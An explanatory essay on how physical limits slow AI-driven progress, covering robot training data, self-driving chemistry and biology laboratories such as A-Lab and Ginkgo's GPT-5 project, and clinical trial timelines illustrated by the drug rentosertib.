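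OpenAI used randomisation to teach Dactyl to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, while a conventional program worked out which faces to turn. In 2019 the real hand solved the cube 60% of the time from ordinary scrambles and 20% from the hardest ones, which need more turns. That was remarkable for skills learned entirely in simulation, but the failure rate would be too high for most factories.

Robots can also finish their training in the real world. In 2019 Stephen James and colleagues taught a robot arm to pick up objects using randomised simulation. They added a model that converted both simulated and real camera images into the same plain style, so the arm's controller received similar images in both settings. With no real-world practice, the arm picked up unfamiliar objects 70% of the time, nearly double the rate with randomisation alone. After 5,000 real attempts it succeeded 91% of the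 time, comparable to an earlier system trained on 580,000 real attempts.

If each attempt took 30 seconds, one arm would need about 200 days for 580,000 attempts and less than two days for 5,000. Simulation therefore cut the real-world practice needed by more than 99% but did not eliminate it. Picking up a single object leaves a fair amount of room for error, though, and the saving may be much smaller for folding clothes or fitting cables.

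### The robot data gap

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable store of robot movements exists. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the journal *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots face a "100,000-year data gap". He based the figure on the time a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model.

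A person reading 240 words a minute without a break would take 100,000 years to read about 12.6 trillion words. Collecting as many hours of robot practice would take 10,000 robots working nonstop for ten years. People can also record training data by steering robots remotely, but an eight-hour shift with one robot produces only eight hours of data.

Waymo's fleet has driven 271 million miles without a driver. At an assumed average of 25 miles per hour, that is about 1,240 years of driving, little more than 1% of Goldberg's figure. Even at its current pace, the fleet would need about a century to collect the rest.

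That comparison also shows a weakness in the estimate. Waymo's cars drive well after far less than 100,000 years on the road, so a useful machine evidently doesn't need that much practice at a single skill. An hour of reading also provides very different data from an hour of movement. A robot's cameras and joints produce a huge number of measurements every second, though many repeat those from the second before.

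Supporters of learning from large datasets also reply that robots no longer have to learn everything from scratch, because developers can build robot controllers on models that have already learned from images and text. Such a model can already recognize a mug and identify the handle as the part people hold. It still has to learn how hard to grip the handle, which text rarely describes and pictures don't show.

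Simulation and videos of people might supply some of the missing practice. Goldberg accepts that simulation has worked very well for walking and acrobatics, but he thinks it has worked much less well for skilled handling of objects. Videos are plentiful, but their flat images don't show a hand's exact three-dimensional movements or the forces it applies. People disagree about how far skills learned in simulation will carry over to real work, as part of a wider dispute about AI.

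Goldberg's solution is to start with conventional engineering. If engineers can make a robot reliable enough for customers to pay for it, the robot can collect data while it works, and its developers can use that data to improve it. His examples are Waymo and Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose robots sort parcels. This approach gets around the shortage of data, but it still takes time, because engineers must first build a useful version, and later improvements depend on how many robots are working.

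### Robots that learn on the job

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented π*0.6, a model that improves through practice. The model first learns a task from human demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task by itself, and a person sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second model estimates at each moment how close the robot is to completing the task.

Those estimates help identify which action caused a failure, a difficult part of learning from practice. A robot that spills coffee at the end of a two-minute job may have made the mistake a minute earlier, when it gripped the handle badly. If the estimated chance of success falls just after the grip, the training program can mark the grip as a poor action. The main model trains on both good and poor actions, each with its label, and the robot then requests only good ones from it.

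On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of jobs the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and others folded laundry in unfamiliar homes and assembled boxes for a factory. The company ran these tests itself, and gains from practice on one task don't show how much the robot would improve at another.

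The loop is similar to Cursor's, but much slower. A robot that takes three minutes to make a coffee can complete 480 attempts in a day if it runs nonstop. Matching the daily number of requests to Cursor's Tab model would take more than 800,000 such robots. Each robot attempt provides much more information than a programmer's decision to accept or reject a line of code, but it also requires a machine, cups and someone to clean up spills.

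How much a system can practise on the job also depends on how much harm its mistakes can do. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars as a case where developers must wait for real-world data and the public may not want to take part while the software still has faults. Narayanan treats the harm from errors as a separate obstacle from the difficulty of collecting data. A coffee robot can fail hundreds of times and waste only milk, so its developers can let it practise long before it is reliable. A car has to be very safe before it can drive among the public, and by then its most serious failures are too rare for it to learn much from them.

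## Automated chemistry and biology laboratories

A laboratory robot repeats a few simple movements on equipment that engineers have arranged for it, whereas a home robot has to cope with unfamiliar kitchens. The laboratory robot can therefore run experiments for days with little help, though each experiment still takes as long as the chemistry or biology requires.

A *self-driving laboratory* combines such robots with software that chooses the experiments. Scientists set a goal, such as a brighter material, and decide which ingredients and conditions may vary. The software picks a recipe, robots carry it out, and instruments measure the product. The software then updates its predictions and picks the next recipe.

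This loop can run quickly when the chemistry is fast. PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University, makes tiny light-emitting crystals in droplets that flow past automatic sensors. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, an average of one every six minutes, and used each result to adjust the next recipe, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*.

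### Choosing the next experiment

Most self-driving laboratories choose experiments by *Bayesian optimisation*, according to *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025). The software fits a statistical model to all the results so far. For every untested recipe x, the model gives a predicted result μ(x) and a measure of its uncertainty σ(x), which is small for recipes close to ones the laboratory has already tried. One common rule then tests the recipe with the highest value of

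μ(x) + κσ(x),

where κ sets how much the search favours the unknown.

Suppose recipe A closely resembles the best one so far and has a predicted brightness of 80, with an uncertainty of 2. Recipe B is unlike anything tested and has a predicted brightness of 70, with an uncertainty of 15. If κ is 1, A scores 82 and B scores 85, so the laboratory tests B. If B has a measured brightness of only 60, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes and the search returns to A. If κ were zero, the search would have tested A first and might never have tried recipes much different from it.

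Standard Bayesian optimisation assumes that every experiment follows the same steps and ends with the same measurement. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation* extends it to use proxy measurements taken partway through an experiment. A laboratory could then drop a poor sample after a quick first test and save the slow final test for better ones.

Bayesian optimisation searches only among the ingredients and conditions people give it. A language model can read papers and propose other ingredients, and OpenAI tried this with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

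### GPT-5 and cell-free protein synthesis

Biologists usually make proteins by growing living cells. In *cell-free protein synthesis*, they break cells open and use the extract, which still contains the machinery for making proteins. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with an energy source, salts and other chemicals. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 searched for a mixture that would make a protein more cheaply.

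GPT-5 designed the experiments for plastic plates with 384 wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes, with four copies of each, and used the remaining wells for controls and calibration. A program rejected any design that the equipment couldn't carry out. Robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory then filled the wells and usually left them at 30°C for 20 hours. The protein glows green, so an instrument could measure each well's brightness to estimate how much protein it had made. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next round.

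| Round | Plates | Different recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without any results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, data tools, a paper on the previous record, better DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little apart from the latest results |
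| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A different way of selecting designs |

The recipe counts for these rounds add up to 28,008, but Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527. For the whole project, they report 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates.

The project took six months. Testing 28,008 recipes one after another, at 20 hours each, would have taken 64 years. The laboratory instead tested an average of about 4,700 recipes per round, but GPT-5 could use the results of one round to design the next only five times.

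Most of the six months must have gone on work other than incubation, such as preparing ingredients, loading machines and fixing problems. If all the plates in a round had incubated together, the six incubations would have taken five days, about 3% of the total. They probably took longer, since the laboratory may not have had room for 146 plates at once. The last three rounds took only two months, so the pace roughly doubled once the process was running well.

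The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, which Olsen and colleagues reported in 2025. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

Part of the saving came from Ginkgo's standard protocol rather than GPT-5's choice of recipes. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier record. The protocol used a fixed amount of each in every reaction, and both amounts were smaller than those Olsen and colleagues had used. At the published prices, this alone would have cut the cost per gram by about 19% if the yield had stayed the same. GPT-5's recipes still had to raise the yield with less extract and DNA.

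The largest improvement came in round 4, when the team changed several things at once. GPT-5 was given internet access and the paper on the previous record, while Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the cell extract. The results don't show how much each change contributed, and Smith and colleagues report no comparison with Bayesian optimisation on the same problem.

The plates were also an imperfect guide to the final test, which used small tubes. Mixtures in tubes get more oxygen and usually make more protein. Among the six best recipes that Smith and colleagues list, the one that made the cheapest protein in tubes had the lowest yield in 384-well plates, so a search that relied on plates alone could have discarded it. The recipe with the highest plate yield made the second most expensive protein in tubes, though the plate measurements varied a good deal.

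People did much of the work around the loop. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols, prepared the solutions, loaded and unloaded the machines, and tested the best recipes in tubes by hand. They also bought the ingredients GPT-5 suggested, where a supplier sold them. In the first round, copies of the same recipe gave very different results, partly because some ingredients formed solids or were hard to dispense accurately. Staff changed the solutions, which cut the typical variation within a plate from over 40% to 17%.

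Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates had serious design faults, including one in which a unit conversion error left only two sugars in each well. When the team tried one of GPT-5's recipes on 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected only six of them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result still has to be shown for other proteins and other versions of the process.

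### A-Lab and the problem of identifying a new material

Identifying the crystals in a mixed powder is much harder than measuring a glowing protein. This difficulty caused problems for A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) claimed that A-Lab could process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a person.

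According to Chemistry World (2024), the A-Lab team reported in November 2023 that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days, running 21 experiments a day. The targets were crystals that computer calculations had predicted to be stable. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each target. Robots mixed and heated the powders, ground up the product, and measured it by *X-ray diffraction*, in which X-rays scatter off a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged.

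Other software compared each pattern with those of known and predicted crystals and estimated how much of the powder was the target. If the target made up more than half, A-Lab counted the attempt as a success and went on to the next target. Otherwise, the software worked out which reactions had gone wrong and proposed new ingredients or temperatures.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined A-Lab's results and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 syntheses that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes.

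| Problem | Syntheses affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated X-ray pattern matched the measurement very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were in the predicted order | 24 |
| Other researchers had already reported the material | 3 |

The most common problem concerns crystals in which two kinds of atom can occupy similar positions. The calculations predicted that each kind would have its own fixed places, but in many known materials with the same ingredients, the two are mixed at random. For example, A-Lab claimed a new compound of lead, tin, antimony and oxygen in which tin and antimony alternate regularly. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and random versions give nearly the same pattern. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measurement with a known random version and some tin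 oxide.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, responded to early criticism in December 2023 with extra data. Chemistry World reports that he accepted a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Szymanski and colleagues responded formally in *Author Correction* (2026). They wrote that readers had misinterpreted their claim of novelty, and that they had meant the materials were new to A-Lab's software, not necessarily to science. They dropped one compound because it had been in the software's training data. They re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and judging four inconclusive, and reviewers checked this analysis. The paper, first called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now has "inorganic" in its title instead of "novel".

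The two sides still disagree about how many products A-Lab identified correctly. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues object that many of those versions were already known. But the correction withdraws the claim that made the original paper famous. The experiments took 17 days, and the correction came more than two years later.

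The feedback loop of learning from failed attempts accounted for only six of the 36 successes in the corrected results. The other 30 came from the initial recipes, which were based on published work.

### Fast loops and false discoveries

A faster laboratory doesn't make an unreliable measurement more reliable. Suppose robots make 1,000 samples, of which ten contain a new material. The analysis detects all ten but also wrongly reports a new material in 5% of the rest, or about 50 samples. Only one claim in six is correct. A laboratory ten times as fast would produce 100 real discoveries and about 500 false ones in the same time, and people would have to check all 600.

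Errors can also misdirect later experiments. A-Lab stopped working on a target once the analysis indicated success, so a false success would have ended the search for a recipe that worked.

A yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden used control substances to guard against some false discoveries. Its software searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast and produced 1,933 hypotheses about how amino acids affect the response to chemical stress, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. AI agents designed the experiments, and robots grew the yeast and measured the results. *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026) reports that the laboratory tested each condition in ten separate cultures.

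Some predictions held up. Arginine, for example, strengthened the effect of caffeine, which slows the growth of yeast. Others failed, including a prediction that lysine would make yeast more vulnerable to high sugar levels. It protected the cells instead. In several experiments with formic acid, a control substance had at least as strong an effect as the amino acid, so the researchers didn't count those results as support for the hypotheses. Without the control, they would have reported several false discoveries.

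This is probably the most interesting result of 2026 for the future of such laboratories, because the software chose scientific questions as well as recipes. But the hypotheses were simple, and the team tested only some of those involving five amino acids. Testing all 1,933 one at a time, at 20 hours each, would take 4.4 years. Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University argued in the journal *Science* in August that algorithms now propose ideas faster than laboratories can test them. He suggests linking laboratories so that they can use one another's results and repeat fewer experiments, Asharq Al-Awsat reports.

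### How many experiments the software saves

Researchers usually measure how much a self-driving laboratory speeds up learning by its *acceleration factor*, the number of experiments an ordinary method needs to reach a target divided by the number the software needs. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies with 63 comparisons and found a median acceleration factor of 6. The factor tends to be larger when more ingredients and conditions can vary.

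The most common comparison is with recipes chosen at random. If a share q of all possible recipes is good enough, the chance that n random experiments all miss is (1 − q)^n. To have an even chance of finding a good recipe, the laboratory needs

n = ln(0.5)/ln(1 − q).

If one recipe in 100 is good enough, n is 69. With an acceleration factor of 6, the software would need about 12 experiments.

That saves materials but not necessarily time. Random experiments don't depend on earlier results, so a laboratory with enough equipment could run all 69 at once. If each experiment takes a day, the random search finishes in one day, while software that waits for each result before choosing the next experiment takes 12. It would also be wrong to multiply the acceleration factor by the number of extra experiments that robots can run, because many of them run in parallel.

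The median may also overstate the software's advantage. Chemists rarely choose recipes at random, so an experienced chemist would probably need fewer than 69 experiments. Most of the comparisons rerun the search on results researchers had already collected, so they leave out broken equipment and failed reactions. Only about 40% of the 111 studies of self-driving laboratories that Adesiji and colleagues found made such a comparison, and teams whose software did badly may have been less willing to publish one.

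Physical tests are rarer and more informative. In one, researchers tried to make films for solar cells under 85 sets of conditions. Bayesian optimisation found four times as many high-performing films as a method that spread its tests evenly across the possible conditions.

Some studies instead report an *enhancement factor*, which compares the best results of the two methods after the same number of experiments. This factor depends heavily on the material, and published values differ more than a hundredfold. If the best possible solar cell converts 20% of the light it receives and a typical one converts 10%, no software can score more than 2, because even one random experiment will usually find something close to the typical cell.

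### The waits that remain

Much of the remaining delay comes before the first experiment. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, a scientist and an engineer may spend weeks turning an idea into instructions for a robot, according to Al-Ittihad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يساعد العلماء على التواصل مع الروبوتات*. The laboratory has built AutoLabs, an AI system that translates a written description into those instructions. Most of this time goes to thinking and communication, so better AI could remove much of the delay.

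Supplies and maintenance are harder to speed up. In November 2026 *Nature* reported on AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that can make and read DNA using more than 20 types of instrument. People still supply its chemicals, maintain its parts and supervise it, according to Playtech.ro's *Inteligența artificială conduce singură un laborator din China*. In the yeast laboratory, people carried some plates between machines that weren't connected. A-Lab's staff refilled powders, cleaned sample holders and dealt with faults, which occurred at an average rate of about 3.9% across its stations over 18 months. They could usually fix one station while the others kept running, but a fault that occurs when nobody is there has to wait.

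Other delays come from the reactions themselves. A-Lab's furnaces warmed up slowly so that some ingredients would react before they evaporated, and reaching 300°C took more than two hours. Samples then heated further, stayed at the final temperature for four hours, and cooled. The X-ray measurement took only eight minutes, so a faster instrument would have saved little time. More furnaces would let the lab process more samples at once, but wouldn't shorten the time each sample takes.

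Shortening a reaction can also make it fail. Szymanski and colleagues describe A-Lab's four-hour heating time as short and say longer heating could have made purer products. Slow reactions were a factor in 11 of the 17 failed targets. Two more targets formed when people reground some of the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures.

Biologists can sometimes shorten a wait by changing the conditions. Ginkgo incubated some of its plates for six hours with shaking instead of 20 hours without it. Waits are harder to shorten in experiments on living cells, because the cells have to grow before anyone can see how a treatment affects their growth. Yeast shows an effect within a day, but most human cells divide more slowly, and effects in patients can take years to appear.

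## Drug development and clinical trials

A drug company usually starts with a *target*, most often a protein that seems to drive a disease. Its chemists look for molecules that act on the target and test the promising ones in cells and animals. The company then asks a regulator for permission to test the best one in people. Automated laboratories can speed up some of the early work, but the trials in people take most of the time. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* puts the route from target to market at 10 to 15 years.

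### Phases, durations and success rates

Trials in people run in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these typical figures, which come from the FDA.

| Phase | Participants | Main question | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
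| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the last column gives a drug entering Phase 1 a 6 to 7% chance of passing all three phases. *Diffusion Models* puts the chance of approval at 7.9%, and *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, puts it at around 12%. These figures probably cover different drugs and years, but in each case about nine in ten drugs fail.

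The median length of clinical development was 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), a report from IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies and sells health data. In the same series, the median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), so the 2025 increase reversed two years of improvement.

Even at the top of the FDA's ranges, the three phases add up to less than seven years. Much of the remaining time probably goes to extra trials within a phase, gaps between trials, and regulatory review.

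### Which waits can shrink

Recruiting patients is one of the longest waits in a trial. In a 2025 report, the IQVIA Institute called it the largest opportunity to shorten trials. If a trial must follow 300 patients for a year each, and each of 50 hospitals enrols one patient every two months, recruitment takes 12 months and the last patient finishes after 24. With 100 hospitals, recruitment takes six months and the trial takes 18. Sponsors can pay to add hospitals, and AI can search medical records for suitable patients, but neither helps much if very few people have the disease.

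Between trials, the company analyses results, raises money, agrees the next design with regulators and signs up hospitals. None of this depends on biology, so money, better organisation and AI could all shorten the gap. Yet Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, names longer gaps between trials as a reason development slowed in 2025.

The time a disease takes to respond is much harder to change. An antibiotic can clear an infection within days, while a drug that slows lung scarring may need a year to show a difference. AI can speed up the measurement at the end of a trial, but the organ still takes as long to heal. For example, *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the FDA qualified an AI tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials.

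Trials also have to look for harm, and the rule that Kalra and Paddock applied to self-driving cars works here too. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, which is the top of the FDA's range for Phase 3. A company can treat those 3,000 people at the same time, but if the injury appears only after five years of use, adding patients to a one-year trial won't reveal it.

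Regulatory review is comparatively short. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary application for a new drug about ten months after accepting it for review, and on a priority application after six. More reviewers or AI assistance could shorten the review, but even instant decisions would remove less than a tenth of a ten-year programme.

### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib shows how much time AI has saved so far. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs and has a median survival of three to four years. Insilico's software picked the protein TNIK as the target, and generative AI then designed a molecule to block it.

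*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from choosing the target to naming a candidate for further testing. Singh estimates that traditional methods would have taken three to four years. The 18-month figure comes from the company itself, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises treating it with caution.

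AI may not account for all of the time saved. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, said in 2026 that getting from discovery to a development candidate typically takes four and a half years. According to City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026), he credited China's talent and research infrastructure with removing about two of those years, and said that adding AI could cut the total to nine to 12 months. By his figures, AI would save around a year and a half.

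Insilico announced the drug candidate rentosertib in February 2021. It then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers and ran a separate Phase 1 trial in China. The first trial in patients, a small Phase 2 study (Phase 2a), enrolled 71 people at 21 sites in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that four equal groups took either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for up to 12 weeks.

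The main sign of benefit was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

A gap of 119 mL is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients. If we assume that individual changes typically vary by 200 mL, two groups of that size could differ by up to about 130 mL by chance. The trial therefore gave Insilico good reason to run a larger one, but left considerable doubt about whether the drug works.

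Those results arrived in 2024. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced the next trial on 7 July 2026, and the first patient took a dose on 9 September. That was at least 20 months after the results of the earlier study, in which each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks.

Insilico Medicine (2026) expects its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat each for 52 weeks. The trial will compare how fast lung capacity declines in patients taking rentosertib and in those taking a placebo. Insilico calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. That claim is disputable because IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* reports that Generate:Biomedicines began a Phase 3 trial of an AI-engineered antibody in December 2025.

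Zuojun Xu, who leads the rentosertib trial, expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if all goes well. The whole project would then have taken 10 to 11 years from the choice of target in about mid-2019. If discovery had taken three to four years, as Singh estimates for traditional methods, the total would have been about 12 to 13 years. On these estimates, faster discovery shortens the project by roughly 15%.

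This last stage could still be shortened. Each patient's year of treatment takes up only a quarter to a third of the period Xu expects, and recruitment, analysis, the application and the review take up the rest. If those other steps took no time, the stage would last only as long as the year of treatment, making it three to four times as fast.

### How AI-discovered drugs fare in trials

Rentosertib is one drug, and the wider record is still short. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a 2024 analysis in which 21 of 24 AI-generated molecules (88%) had passed Phase 1, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65%. If each molecule had a 65% chance of passing, 21 or more would pass only about 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. At the FDA's figure of 70%, that would happen about 4% of the time.

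More recent data support the same conclusion. Roland reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies passed Phase 1 in the latest three-year period, well above the rate for similar companies' programmes without AI. IQVIA checked that each programme used AI, so the sample is fairly small.

In Phase 2 the advantage mostly disappears. The 2024 analysis found a success rate of about 40%, and Roland found AI-enabled programmes on a par with others. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the financial data company PitchBook compared 40% for AI companies with 29% for the industry. But the 40% figure is based on only ten completed trials. If every drug had a 29% chance of success regardless of AI, ten trials would still produce four or more successes about a third of the time. A later figure of 45%, in PYMNTS's *AI Drug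 Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*, is also based on limited data. Too few AI-enabled drugs have completed Phase 3 to compare success rates there.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a likely explanation. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it. AI appears to be good at designing molecules that do well on these tests. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and even a well-designed molecule will fail if it acts on the wrong target.

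The Phase 1 advantage could also come from the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A fair test would compare AI and non-AI drugs aimed at the same targets.

Roland points out that if AI were only pushing weak drugs through Phase 1, more of them would fail in Phase 2, which hasn't happened. A real increase in Phase 1 success from 70% to 88%, with later rates unchanged, would give companies a quarter more approved drugs from the same number of candidates, but each trial would take as long as before.

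As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Zasocitinib is the closest to approval, with a decision due in early 2027, but people disagree about whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Several other candidates have failed or stalled. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) mentions a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS that didn't get past an early trial, and *AI in Drug Discovery* lists disappointments at Recursion, Exscientia and BenevolentAI.

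### Better tests or more compounds

Drug companies have had much faster tools before. Through the 1980s and 1990s, new methods increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

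Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a mathematical model to explain how both things could happen. Each drug candidate has a score on a laboratory test and a score for how well it would do in patients. Both scores follow bell curves, and the correlation between them, written ρ, measures how well the test predicts the outcome. The test is useless if ρ is 0 and ranks every candidate correctly if ρ is 1. A company develops only the candidates whose test score passes a threshold, and it can set a stricter threshold if it tests more compounds.

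Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, raising ρ, the correlation between a test's results and clinical outcomes, by 0.1 improved a company's choice of compounds more than testing ten times as many. In some cases, such a change could offset a hundredfold difference in testing. They think many drug researchers would regard a change of 0.1 as small or be unable to measure it.

A compound that scores y standard deviations above average on the test averages only ρy standard deviations above average in patients, where ρ is the correlation between test score and benefit in patients. Testing more compounds raises the best score slowly, because extreme values are rare on a bell curve. The best of 1,000 typically scores about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. Raising ρ increases the real benefit at every score. The table applies this to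 the compound with the highest test score.

| Compounds tested | Expected result in patients, ρ = 0.4 | Expected result in patients, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 100,000 | 1.75 | 2.19 |

The results are measured in standard deviations above the average compound. A company that screens 1,000 compounds with the better test can expect a better drug than one that screens 10,000 with the worse test.

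Several mediocre tests are also a poor substitute for one good test. Scannell and Bosley considered a case in which one candidate in ten would succeed and each test passes only the top tenth. With a perfect test, a company would screen ten candidates for every good one it finds. With one test at ρ = 0.9 it would screen 14, with two at 0.7 it would screen 33, and with three at 0.6 it would screen 70, because each imperfect test rejects some good candidates.

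These results come from a model, and real companies rarely know the correlation for their own tests. Scannell and Bosley's account of the history is also a hypothesis. They suspect that the best tests tend to fall out of use because, once a test has led to good treatments for a disease, companies move on to other diseases, where the available tests predict less well.

The model fits the early record of AI drugs reasonably well. Software that designs more molecules, or safer ones, helps little in Phase 2 if the company still chooses its targets using cells and mice that poorly predict results in patients. AI could help much more by improving those predictions. But to find out how well a new test predicts, researchers have to compare it with results in people, which again requires slow trials.

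Old trials can supply some of those results, and several companies now use AI to simulate trials with virtual patients. KSL reports that one of them, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its predictions for several trials in July 2026, before the results were known. Five of the first six were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well 11% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. Some of these simulations take a month or less, so they would be very useful for deciding which trials to run if they stay accurate across many more drugs.

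### Surrogate endpoints

Drug researchers call a proxy measure a *surrogate endpoint* when a trial uses it to judge a drug, as trials for accelerated approval do.

HIV drug trials have used a surrogate successfully. Early trials counted how many patients developed AIDS or died. By the late 1990s, researchers had good evidence that drug combinations that lowered the amount of virus in the blood, the *viral load*, also prevented illness and death, and the FDA began to accept viral load as proof of benefit. Researchers can now show within 24 to 48 weeks that a drug controls the virus, instead of waiting years for enough patients to fall ill. Viral load is a reliable measure because the virus itself causes the damage. A low viral load doesn't rule out side effects, so researchers still have to check for them separately.

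Novartis's heart drug pelacarsen shows how a plausible surrogate can mislead. The drug lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood and that doctors associate with heart disease. In September 2026 Novartis said that pelacarsen had not reduced the risk of major heart attacks or strokes in a late-stage trial. BioinvestGPT had predicted success, its only wrong prediction among the six. If regulators had accepted lower lipoprotein(a) as sufficient, patients could have taken the drug for years without reducing that risk.

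The pelacarsen result alone doesn't show why the surrogate failed. Lipoprotein(a) may matter less than researchers thought, for example, or treatment may need to start earlier in life to help. A surrogate becomes trustworthy when several drugs have changed it and patients have benefited each time, so a trial of the first drug of a new kind usually can't rely on one. As a compromise, the rentosertib trial measures lung capacity, which is closely tied to the disease and declines measurably within 52 weeks. A trial that waited for differences in survival would probably take several years.

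### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He calls this the "compressed 21st century" (*Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, the results Amodei imagines include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

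Amodei imagines an AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which would design and direct experiments as well as analyse data. He argues that much of biology's progress comes from a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that the same researchers often make several of them. This suggests to him that skill matters more than luck, and that a very large number of highly skilled AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

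Amodei also describes what would hold them back. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some questions lack good data, and some systems are too complex to predict. Laws and human habits slow things down, and physical laws set absolute limits. Shimabukuro (2026) stresses that Amodei explicitly allows for animal experiments, hardware design and clinical trials. Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. So he treats the minimum time the work takes as a firmer limit than the amount of work AI can do.

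The length of clinical trials is the main objection to Amodei's timetable. If development takes a median of ten years, a drug that enters Phase 1 when powerful AI arrives would typically reach patients just as the longest period in his timetable ends. Researchers would have no time left in that period to learn from its results, then design and test a successor.

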